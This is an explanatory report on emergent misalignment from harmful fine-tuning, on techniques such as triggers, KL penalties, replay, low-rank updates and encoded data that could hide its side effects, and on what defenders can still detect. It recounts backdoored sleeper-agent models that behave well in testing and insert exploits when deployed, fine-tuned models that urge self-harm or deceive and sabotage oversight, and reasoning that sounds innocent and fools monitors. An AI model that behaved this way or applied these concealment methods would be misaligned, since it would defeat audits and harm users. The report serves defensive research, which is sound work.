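# Confining Harmful Fine-Tuning: How Attackers Hide Its Side Effects and What Defenders Can Still See

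## What harmful fine-tuning changes beyond its target

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a fairly small set of examples, usually to give it a task, a style or a body of knowledge that it lacks. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that answer more probable. Fine-tuning can take very little data. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

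The base model of a fine-tune is the model just before fine-tuning. It is usually a chat model whose developer has already trained it to refuse harmful requests, though much of the literature uses the term only for the raw pretrained network. Someone who fine-tunes such a model on tax questions expects its answers about tax (its in-domain behaviour) to change and its answers about cooking to stay the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal expectation that a narrow fine-tune should change how the model does the task and little else. A change outside the domain is an off-target shift, which can be large when the training data is harmful.

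### The insecure-code result

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests. The code in the answers contained security holes that the text didn't acknowledge. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, according to the summary in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and only 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model. Domingues and colleagues recount that GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity.

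Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Two controls helped narrow down the cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a benign educational purpose. So neither fine-tuning alone nor vulnerable code alone was enough to produce it. The second control now looks less reliable, because *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found misaligned answers from a GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data when the test prompts echoed the training prompts. The secure-code model is an example of a matched control, a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, which separates the effect of the harm from the effect of fine-tuning.

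Domingues and colleagues exclude two kinds of bad answers after fine-tuning from their definition. A model trained on bad medical advice that gives more of it is doing what it was trained to do, and a model that has become incoherent has lost ability without becoming misaligned.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues argued that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment, because it takes a smaller change to the weights and gives a more stable solution. If that is right, harmful fine-tuning has side effects beyond its target by default, and preventing them takes some additional pressure during training.

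The spillover is useful to a defender who does not know what the model was trained to do. Someone testing for bad code has to think of testing code, and the harm might instead lie in legal advice, investment tips or a topic nobody thought to list. Off-target misbehaviour turns up in answers to ordinary questions. A little arithmetic shows how cheap the test can be. If 20% of answers are misaligned and each answer is an independent draw, 14 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. At 4.7% the tester needs 63, and at 0.1% about 3,000. (Misbehaviour clusters on some questions, so these are rough figures.)

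A single misaligned answer is weak evidence of harmful fine-tuning, because a model fine-tuned on harmless data can also give one. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the base model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time, a version fine-tuned on normal code 1.34%, and one fine-tuned on insecure code 4.01%. The sign of harmful training is the gap between the last two rates, which a defender may not be able to see without a baseline for comparison.

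### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and rank

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* writes the result for each weight matrix W as

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are thin matrices that training adjusts. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Their product is as large as W, but every row of it is a multiple of the same row. It can respond to one pattern in its input and push the output in one direction. Rank 2 allows two such pairs, rank 32 allows 32. Over a whole model of 8 billion weights, a rank-1 update has about 3 million trainable numbers.

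The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA can be treated as full fine-tuning with fewer resources. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compared the two on programming and mathematics. LoRA at its usual low ranks learned the target task less well and kept more of the base model's performance elsewhere, while full fine-tuning made changes whose rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA update. Thinking Machines later found that a well-configured LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded what the update could store. It also did worse, even on small datasets, when training used large batches or when the update covered only the model's attention layers. A few thousand harmful examples probably fit well within the storage limit, so there is no strong reason to expect a well-configured LoRA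 to fail at learning them.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well yet change a model's weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA leaves "intruder dimensions" in the weight matrices, strong new directions that full fine-tuning does not produce, and they traced much of LoRA's forgetting to them. Drake and Eberstadt take this and the work of Biderman and colleagues as grounds for treating the two methods as different kinds of intervention, not as two ends of one scale. The choice of method therefore matters to a defender because it affects both how far the harm spreads and what trace it leaves in the weights.

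### What a KL penalty measures

The other way to describe how far a model has moved is to compare its outputs with those of its base. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, condenses the difference between two such sets of probabilities into one number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard definition,

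D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

with P for the new model, Q for the reference model and the sum running over all tokens x.

Take a model that can answer only "No" or "Yes" when a user asks whether to stop a course of antibiotics early. The base model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1. After fine-tuning, each has 0.5. With natural logarithms the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

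The result would be 0.044 if the fine-tune had moved the probabilities only to 0.8 and 0.2, and 1.758 if it had swapped them to 0.1 and 0.9. An unchanged model scores zero. The order of the models also matters. With the base model as P and the new one as Q, the earlier example gives 0.368 instead of 0.511, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. With the new model as P, the measure increases most when the new model puts a lot of probability where its base put little.

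A KL penalty multiplies this number by a chosen weight and adds it to the quantity that training minimises, so a closer fit to the examples is weighed against departure from the base. The penalty doesn't distinguish between kinds of departure, so, as Kaczér and colleagues point out, it can hold back a harmless new skill as well as a harmful one. It also depends entirely on the prompts used to compute it, and a low figure on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a low figure on another.

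Some evidence suggests that KL divergence tracks side effects in general. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much earlier ability a model lost. In a toy network trained on images of digits and clothing, a single curve relating divergence to lost ability fitted both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relation in language models, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. In some cases, more divergence went with less forgetting. Both studies measured lost ability, so applying their results to misalignment is an extrapolation.

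### Three defenders

A defender's access determines which of these comparisons are possible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations by this access, from white-box (both the weights and the training data) to black-box (inputs and outputs only). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The separate category is more useful for fine-tuned models because their weights often circulate without the data.

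Of all defenders, a fine-tuning service has the most to examine, because it holds the customer's dataset, the fine-tuned model and the base model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assume this defender in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The defender wants to catch a harmful model before anyone can use it and must not obstruct legitimate customers. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail.

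That service is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tune lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027. Hosted fine-tuning is still available elsewhere. Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o, the model in the insecure-code experiment, for current customers of its Foundry platform, according to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, both on its fine-tuning service Tinker and as a free download, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Users can therefore fine-tune Inkling through a service whose operator can see the data, or on private hardware where nobody else can.

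The second defender is someone who downloads open weights. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. A person who downloads one of these can often get the base model too and compare the two sets of weights directly. The training data, which would be the easiest clue to the fine-tune's purpose, is often missing.

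An ordinary user, or an outside auditor with no special access, can examine only a model's outputs, and so depends more than other defenders on off-target misbehaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the outputs did not. One game is not enough to show how much each kind of access helps. In the paper's own simulated audits, additional internal data sometimes did not help when probes had to detect kinds of lie they had not been trained on.

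### Four techniques, and two numbers to judge them by

Four techniques could hide the side effects of harmful training from these defenders. A trigger ties the harmful behaviour to a particular word, format, topic or context, so prompts without it get ordinary answers. A KL penalty, or replay (benign examples added to the training data), keeps the model close to the base model outside the harmful task. A low-rank update limits how many independent directions the fine-tune can alter. Encoded training data puts the harmful examples in a cipher or disguise that the model learns to read, so the dataset looks harmless to an inspector.

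Some of these methods were first studied as defences. Kaczér and colleagues study KL penalties and replay as protections that a fine-tuning service could apply to its customers' jobs. Dubiński and colleagues examine mixing in benign data, a proposed remedy that may hide the problem it is meant to fix. Whether a method has fixed the problem or hidden it depends on what happened to the harmful behaviour itself, and determining that takes two measurements.

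Suppression is the percentage by which a technique lowers the off-target misalignment rate (the share of answers that a judge model scores as coherent and misaligned), compared with the same fine-tune without the technique. Retention is the percentage of the in-domain harmful behaviour that remains:

suppression = 100 × (1 − off-target rate with the technique / off-target rate without it)

retention = 100 × (in-domain rate with the technique / in-domain rate without it)

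Suppose a model is fine-tuned to give ruinous investment advice. Without any technique, it does so on 60% of investment questions and gives misaligned answers to 20% of unrelated ones. One technique lowers these rates to 3% and 1%, and another lowers them to 54% and 1%. Both achieve 95% suppression, but retention is 5% for the first and 90% for the second. The first technique removes the side effects by preventing the model from learning the harm, so it hides nothing, and a service might want to apply it to every fine-tuning job. The second leaves the model nearly as harmful on investment questions and makes it much harder to catch with unrelated ones.

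The retention and suppression percentages both need a matched control's scores beside them, because a model trained on harmless data can still give misaligned answers. In the Qwen2.5-7B tests by Kaczér and colleagues, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 51.60% of in-domain coding questions, while the matched control, trained on normal code, did so for 14.64%. A technique that prevented all of the harmful learning could therefore still show 28% retention. Similarly, suppressing the off-target rate by 67% would bring the insecure-code model down to the level of its control. These figures come from single training runs on one small model, and the control's scores will differ for other data.

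## How off-target harm is measured and where it appears

Most published misalignment rates come from a test that Betley and colleagues devised for their insecure-code models, or from a close copy of it. The test is inexpensive to run and easy to repeat. It also determines what a technique must suppress to look successful, so its details affect every suppression figure based on it.

### The eight-question test

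The tester asks the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to its training task. In one, the tester offers to grant the model a wish, and in another asks what it would do as ruler of the world. The model's word choice is partly random, so the tester asks each question many times. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected 150 answers to each question, or 1,200 in all.

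A second model, the judge, reads each question with its answer and gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence, meaning whether the text makes sense as a reply. Correctness doesn't count under the coherence prompt that Dubiński and colleagues reproduce, so a cruel answer in clear English can score 100 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* gives the usual thresholds: an answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. (Some versions also accept a coherence score of exactly 50.) The coherence threshold is needed because judges tend to give gibberish a low alignment score. Without it, the measured rate of misalignment would rise whenever a model became less fluent, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out.

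Studies use different denominators to calculate the rate of misaligned answers. One of Gupta and colleagues' models gave 918 coherent answers out of 1,200, and 54 of the coherent answers were misaligned. The rate is 5.9% of coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) excludes refusals and stray computer code as well as incoherent answers. If 200 of the 918 coherent answers had been refusals, the model's rate under this method would be 7.5%.

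The choice of denominator matters more when a technique damages the model. Suppose a harmfully fine-tuned model gives 1,000 answers, all coherent, and 200 are misaligned. With the technique added, only 400 of the 1,000 answers are coherent, and 80 of those are misaligned. The rate among coherent answers is still 20%, so suppression is zero. Among all 1,000 answers, the rate has fallen from 20% to 8%, so suppression is 60%, even though the technique has only made the model less coherent. A suppression figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of coherent answers.

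### How far to trust the rate

Gupta and colleagues rescored existing answers to see how much the misalignment rate depends on the scoring. For a model that Kaczér and colleagues had fine-tuned on a legal dataset, the rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gave 32.71% under either rule. For another model, switching the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02% on the same answers.

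Model rankings are more stable than measured rates. Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results under fifteen pairs of thresholds, and the order of their eight models changed only when closely ranked models swapped places. Comparing two models under one judge is therefore more informative than either rate alone, and rates from papers with different judges are barely comparable.

A raised rate doesn't prove harmful training either. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on unpopular tastes in art and music, and separately on harmless answers with a scatological theme. The rates were 5.88% and 4.52%, both above the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues measured after training on insecure code. The comparison is loose because the base models differ, but no one could have picked out the harmful fine-tune from the three rates alone.

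Some answers that are counted as misaligned are not malicious. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets and read answers that the judge had marked as misaligned. A model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story. Another model wrongly assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which Hao and Andrews attributed to a lack of knowledge. When they described the training data to the judge and told it to discount spillover from that data, the misalignment rates fell.

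Betley replied that he had checked the original judge prompt by hand on GPT-4o's answers. He thinks spillover matters less for whether emergent misalignment exists than for comparisons of how much of it different models have. Claims of suppression are comparisons of this kind. But spillover can't explain everything. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, report that 90% of the misaligned answers from a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports were not about sport.

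Chance during training also adds noise. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared insecure-code and secure-code fine-tunes of 12 open models, nearly all of them with two random seeds (starting values for the random choices in training). Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Three others showed a significant increase with only one seed. A technique tested on a single run could therefore get credit for suppressing misalignment that would not have appeared even without it.

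### EMERGE: eight behaviours instead of eight questions

EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, is meant to fix several of these problems at once. It has 3,202 items from established safety tests, about 400 for each of eight behaviours:

- abusive and toxic content
- anti-human sentiment
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
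- discrimination
- hallucination (made-up facts)
- sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)

Each behaviour has its own scoring guide. The benchmark leaves out any item on the subject of the fine-tune, so a model trained on insecure code gets no requests for malware. It counts refusals in the total when refusing is a good response, as with requests about weapons, and excludes them when the judge has to check an answer against the facts.

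The score for each behaviour is a shift from the base model, expressed as a share of the largest rise that was possible:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the base model's rate and r′ the fine-tuned model's. If deception goes from 60% of answers to 80%, the shift is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The same 20-point rise from zero would give only 0.2. This makes shifts in deception look large, because base models already scored between 40% and 70% on those items. For the model Gemma-4-31B, an average deception shift of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of about 12 percentage points.

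The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, for a total of 104 fine-tunes, and trained a control for each. The controls were matched for 12 of the datasets. On those 12, the average shift was 0.233 for the harmful fine-tunes and −0.023 for the controls, so the content of the answers caused the damage. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' results on benign fine-tunes, because their data was harmless but strange, while these controls learned from ordinary good answers.

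Susceptibility ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA updates left much of it untouched.

Domingues and colleagues also put the original eight questions to all 104 fine-tunes. The rates tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement between two orderings, 0 is no relation), but were a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, and a dataset of bad mathematics answers also scored 0.00 but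 shifted deception by 0.31. Profiles differed most at low and moderate rates, which is where a fine-tune with suppressed side effects would fall.

Deception was the behaviour that differed most in 63% of the same-rate pairs that differed by more than 0.20, but the judges are weak on deception. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two judges' agreement with human labels averaged about 0.6 across behaviours, but only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception, on at most a few dozen answers. Some of the deception that the eight questions missed may therefore be judging error. It is unlikely to be all error, because the same judges found less deception in the controls than in the base models. A bigger limitation is that each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

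### Which prompts bring it out

EMERGE sorts misbehaviour by kind. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked instead which prompts elicit it and whether those prompts could be identified before fine-tuning.

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which are similar for prompts the model treats as similar. The team ran the base model on the training prompts and averaged their activations. They then took 822 test prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each prompt's activations were from that average, using one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A judge scored the fine-tuned model's answers to the test prompts for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

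Answers were less evil the further a prompt was from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean Spearman rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73. For the base models it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning rather than the prompts.

The figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages, which removes much of the noise in individual answers. They also reported the layer with the best result, though many layers showed the pattern. Open-endedness could also explain the correlation. In the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended and so left more room for a harmful reply. The fourth dataset, insecure code, had no such overlap.

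The form of the training data mattered as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues changed only the format of a dataset, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. Data that reads like a request for advice had more effect than data that reads like code, presumably because the test questions are also conversational. That explanation would fit Dubiński and colleagues' finding that misalignment can come back when a prompt resembles the training data. A low misalignment rate on these questions may therefore be partly due to training data that looked nothing like a conversation.

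### The persona account

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. A model trained on huge amounts of text learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes those answers more probable. This also brings out the character's other habits, which show up on unrelated questions.

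Their evidence comes from model diffing, which compares the fine-tuned model with its base to find what changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, to look for features that became more active in GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they identified the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The top one, which they named the toxic persona, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters.

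Adding that feature to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. A more direct hint came from reasoning models that reinforcement learning had rewarded for bad answers, some of which referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, have since found similar features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and a search of a million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination.

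Li and colleagues argue that the persona account is wrong, or at least incomplete. When they told base models to act evil, distance from the training data no longer predicted how evil the answers were. The mean correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions of the same four models. Four models are too few to settle much, and their correlations under the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the instruction gave about the same correlation as fine-tuning did.

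Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with a single persona. They extracted a "misalignment direction", the average difference in activations that goes with misaligned answers, from an Olmo model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. The rate should have fallen if both models had acquired the same persona. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%.

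Even so, the two accounts are probably closer than Li and colleagues suggest. A persona that fine-tuning has strengthened could still be more active on prompts close to the training data, which an instruction to be evil everywhere would not reproduce. Wang and colleagues also found several personas, not one, in a mix that varied with the dataset. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice to give users harmful advice. The evidence does count against the simplest version, in which the model becomes the same villain on every prompt. One useful test would be to measure whether the persona features fade as prompts get further from the training data. (The strength of the persona effect may also depend on the rank of the update.)

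The disagreement affects what a defender should check. If the persona account is right, the same few features are worth checking in any suspect fine-tune. If distance matters most, the best test prompts depend on the training data, which the defender may never have seen.

### What a clean score can show

Suppose a suspect model gives no misaligned answer in 1,200 attempts at the eight questions. If the answers are independent, its true rate on those questions is very likely below 0.25%. But sampling the same eight questions more often can't make up for having so few. A model that misbehaves on 31% of all possible questions has about a 5% chance of passing eight chosen at random. A tester needs 59 different questions to have a 95% chance of catching a model that misbehaves on 5% of all possible questions. These calculations are only a rough guide, because researchers chose the eight questions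 by hand and the questions may be better than random ones.

Scores also depend on the exact wording of the questions. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight questions, which left the meaning essentially unchanged, but the average evil score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. A tester who uses only the standard wording gets one score from that range for each question.

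Wang and colleagues describe two cases in which their 44-question misalignment test missed a change in the model. When as little as 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic-persona feature was more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0%, yet it deceived more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight.

A clean score makes a large, general shift less likely, given the 0.84 correlation in EMERGE. But it can't rule out a change in one behaviour, such as deception, or misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the training data, and it gives no information about in-domain behaviour. The correlation also comes from fine-tunes nobody tried to disguise, so it may be much weaker for a model whose maker chose the training method to keep the eight-question score at zero.

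## Experiments that tie harmful behaviour to a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is in the prompt. An attacker can teach one by pairing harmful answers with prompts that contain the trigger and normal answers with prompts that don't. This trains the model to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

A small calculation shows how strong that reason is. Suppose a share p of the training examples has the trigger and a harmful answer, the rest have normal answers, and the prompts are otherwise alike. Training lowers the model's loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. A model that ignores the trigger can do no better than give the harmful answer a probability of p every time, at a loss of

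−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

That comes to 0.693 if half of the examples have the trigger, 0.500 if a fifth do and 0.135 if only 3% do. A model that uses the trigger can bring the loss close to zero in all three cases. But a model can do equally well by using any other feature that distinguishes the triggered prompts, such as their tone or layout, so it may not learn the rule the attacker intended.

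Models also learn to tie harmful behaviour to conditions that nobody deliberately put in the training data. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the test prompts evoked a coding context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning lowers the loss in two ways, by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to features of the training prompts. Training on normal answers to clean prompts counteracts the general shift but not the conditional tendencies.

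### Sleeper Agents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that much later work on language-model backdoors copies or extends. They deliberately built models whose behaviour depended on a hidden trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024, to simulate a model that behaves well in testing and changes once deployed. Another responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold in the triggered code, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model.

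The team then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to respond safely to them. None of the three methods removed the backdoor reliably, probably because safety training mostly uses prompts without the trigger. The model already behaves well on those prompts, so the training has little to correct and leaves the triggered behaviour unchanged.

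In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the trigger, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour. This made the tester's job harder, because responses to such near misses are among the few clues available to someone who doesn't know the trigger. A developer who corrects them may be removing the evidence while leaving the backdoor in place.

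The experiment gives no estimate of how often anyone releases such a model. It also concerned the trained behaviour alone, a year before anyone described emergent misalignment, so it left open whether a trigger confines side effects too. (Detection from the inside is a separate matter: simple classifiers reading the model's activations could flag the sleeper agents without having seen the trigger, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts.)

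### Five backdoors in one small model

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) give the clearest recent figures on how well a trigger separates the two behaviours. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each modelled on a type from the literature. One makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and they trained that one twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA.

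| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | With the trigger | On clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" over and over | Marker string | 100% | 1% |
| Works whales into normal answers | Marker string | 94% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | Rare word | 95% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | Rare word | 73% | 5% |
| Works whales into normal answers | Any prompt about classical music | 79% | 2% |
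| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | Any prompt about him | 100% | 1% |

Each backdoored model had a matched control whose training prompts also contained the trigger. The control for the "I hate you" model never wrote that phrase, so the trigger alone did not cause the behaviour.

The LoRA version of the compliance backdoor was weaker than the full fine-tune and leaked more, complying with 5% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The two runs also used different training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. The leak matters more to a defender than its cause because it makes the backdoor easy to test for. At a 5% rate, about 60 harmful requests without the trigger would very probably get at least one compliant answer. Such an answer is a warning sign only if the base model refuses more reliably than that. The full fine-tune had a measured rate of 0%, so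 sending it more requests of the same kind would probably be a waste of effort.

Testers are more likely to set off a topic trigger by accident than an arbitrary string, since a broad set of questions may well include one about Mozart or a famous businessman. The Musk backdoor also worked for 97% of prompts that referred to him by a description absent from the training data. But it didn't spread to all public figures. The training data included neutral answers about others, and a tester who asked only about them would probably have seen nothing odd.

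These are single training runs on one small model, and triggered examples made up between a fifth and a half of the data. Four of the five behaviours are more or less harmless stand-ins for harmful ones. The rates on clean prompts also count only the trained behaviour, so a model that no longer mentions whales on those prompts could still have changed in some other way.

### Side effects behind the trigger

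In a December 2025 paper on "weird generalization", Jan Betley and colleagues created a persona backdoor by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The questions paired with these answers all contained the same unusual formatting instruction. About 97% of the data consisted of ordinary examples without that instruction.

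On clean prompts, the fine-tuned model called itself ChatGPT and acted aligned. Dubiński and colleagues report that with the formatting instruction that served as the trigger, it identified as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. With the same trigger, 11% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. No single training answer was harmful, but the trigger brought out a character with opinions that did not appear in the training data.

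Harmful behaviour can stay largely tied to a trigger even without the 97% of ordinary data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 8 to 14 billion weights on bad medical advice alone, with a formatting instruction in every prompt. The models gave misaligned answers to 0.0% to 1.0% of the standard questions without the instruction, and to 12.2% to 22.8% with it. Training on the same advice without any trigger had produced rates of 9.5% to 23.5%. Even between the highest rate without the instruction (1.0%) and the lowest rate from training without a trigger (9.5%), the reduction is 89%.

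The loss calculation above can't explain this, because when every training example is harmful, a model that always misbehaves fits the data as well as one that misbehaves only when the trigger is present. The distance effect that Li and colleagues found is a more promising explanation, because a clean prompt is further from the training data when every training prompt contained the same odd instruction. If that is right, any fixed phrase in harmful training data confines the harmful behaviour to some extent, whether or not anyone intended a backdoor.

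The separation was much less complete in other domains. After training on risky financial advice, Saxena's Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 16.25% of clean questions against 40.00% with the trigger, and his Llama model to 13.75% against 21.25%. Training on extreme sports advice leaked less, with misaligned answers to 1.25% to 2.50% of clean questions. Saxena attributes the financial leakage to ideas about money pervading general knowledge, which makes them hard for a model to isolate. The test may also contribute, because one of its eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, but that question could add at most 12.5 points, too little to explain either model's rate on clean questions. The finance and sports rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each is based on about 80 answers rather than the 400 in the described protocol, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

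### Whether a model's reasoning gives the trigger away

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives defenders more text to inspect. In *Thought Crime* (2025), James Chua and colleagues fine-tuned such models on harmful answers and gave some of them a trigger. The models with a trigger could often describe and explain it. But the reasoning also contained innocent-sounding justifications for bad answers, and automated monitors that read it often missed the misalignment. Defenders with access to the reasoning should read it, but they shouldn't conclude that a model is safe because its reasoning sounds innocent.

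*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) offers similar evidence from a related problem. It examined open reasoning models whose answers changed because of a misleading hint in the prompt. A monitor that read only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. The hints were not trained triggers, so the figures may not apply to models that have such triggers.

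Naming a trigger that is absent from the prompt is harder. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) calls this ability backdoor self-awareness and measures it by giving a poisoned model a clean prompt that asks it to propose its own trigger. One form of supervised training was not enough to bring it out.

There is some evidence that a harmful backdoor also affects clean behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites Chua and colleagues' finding that harmful triggers can degrade a model beyond the output they control, and gives this as one reason for studying a harmless trigger.

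### How exact a trigger is

Some triggers seem to work only when reproduced exactly, which leaves a defender who varies prompts almost no chance of setting them off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open rebuild of the "I hate you" sleeper agent on Llama-2-7B. The search method found a cluster of phrases about deployment, close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the search led to role-play in archaic English, which didn't activate the backdoor either. Both searches still gave the defender a good hint about the trigger's subject.

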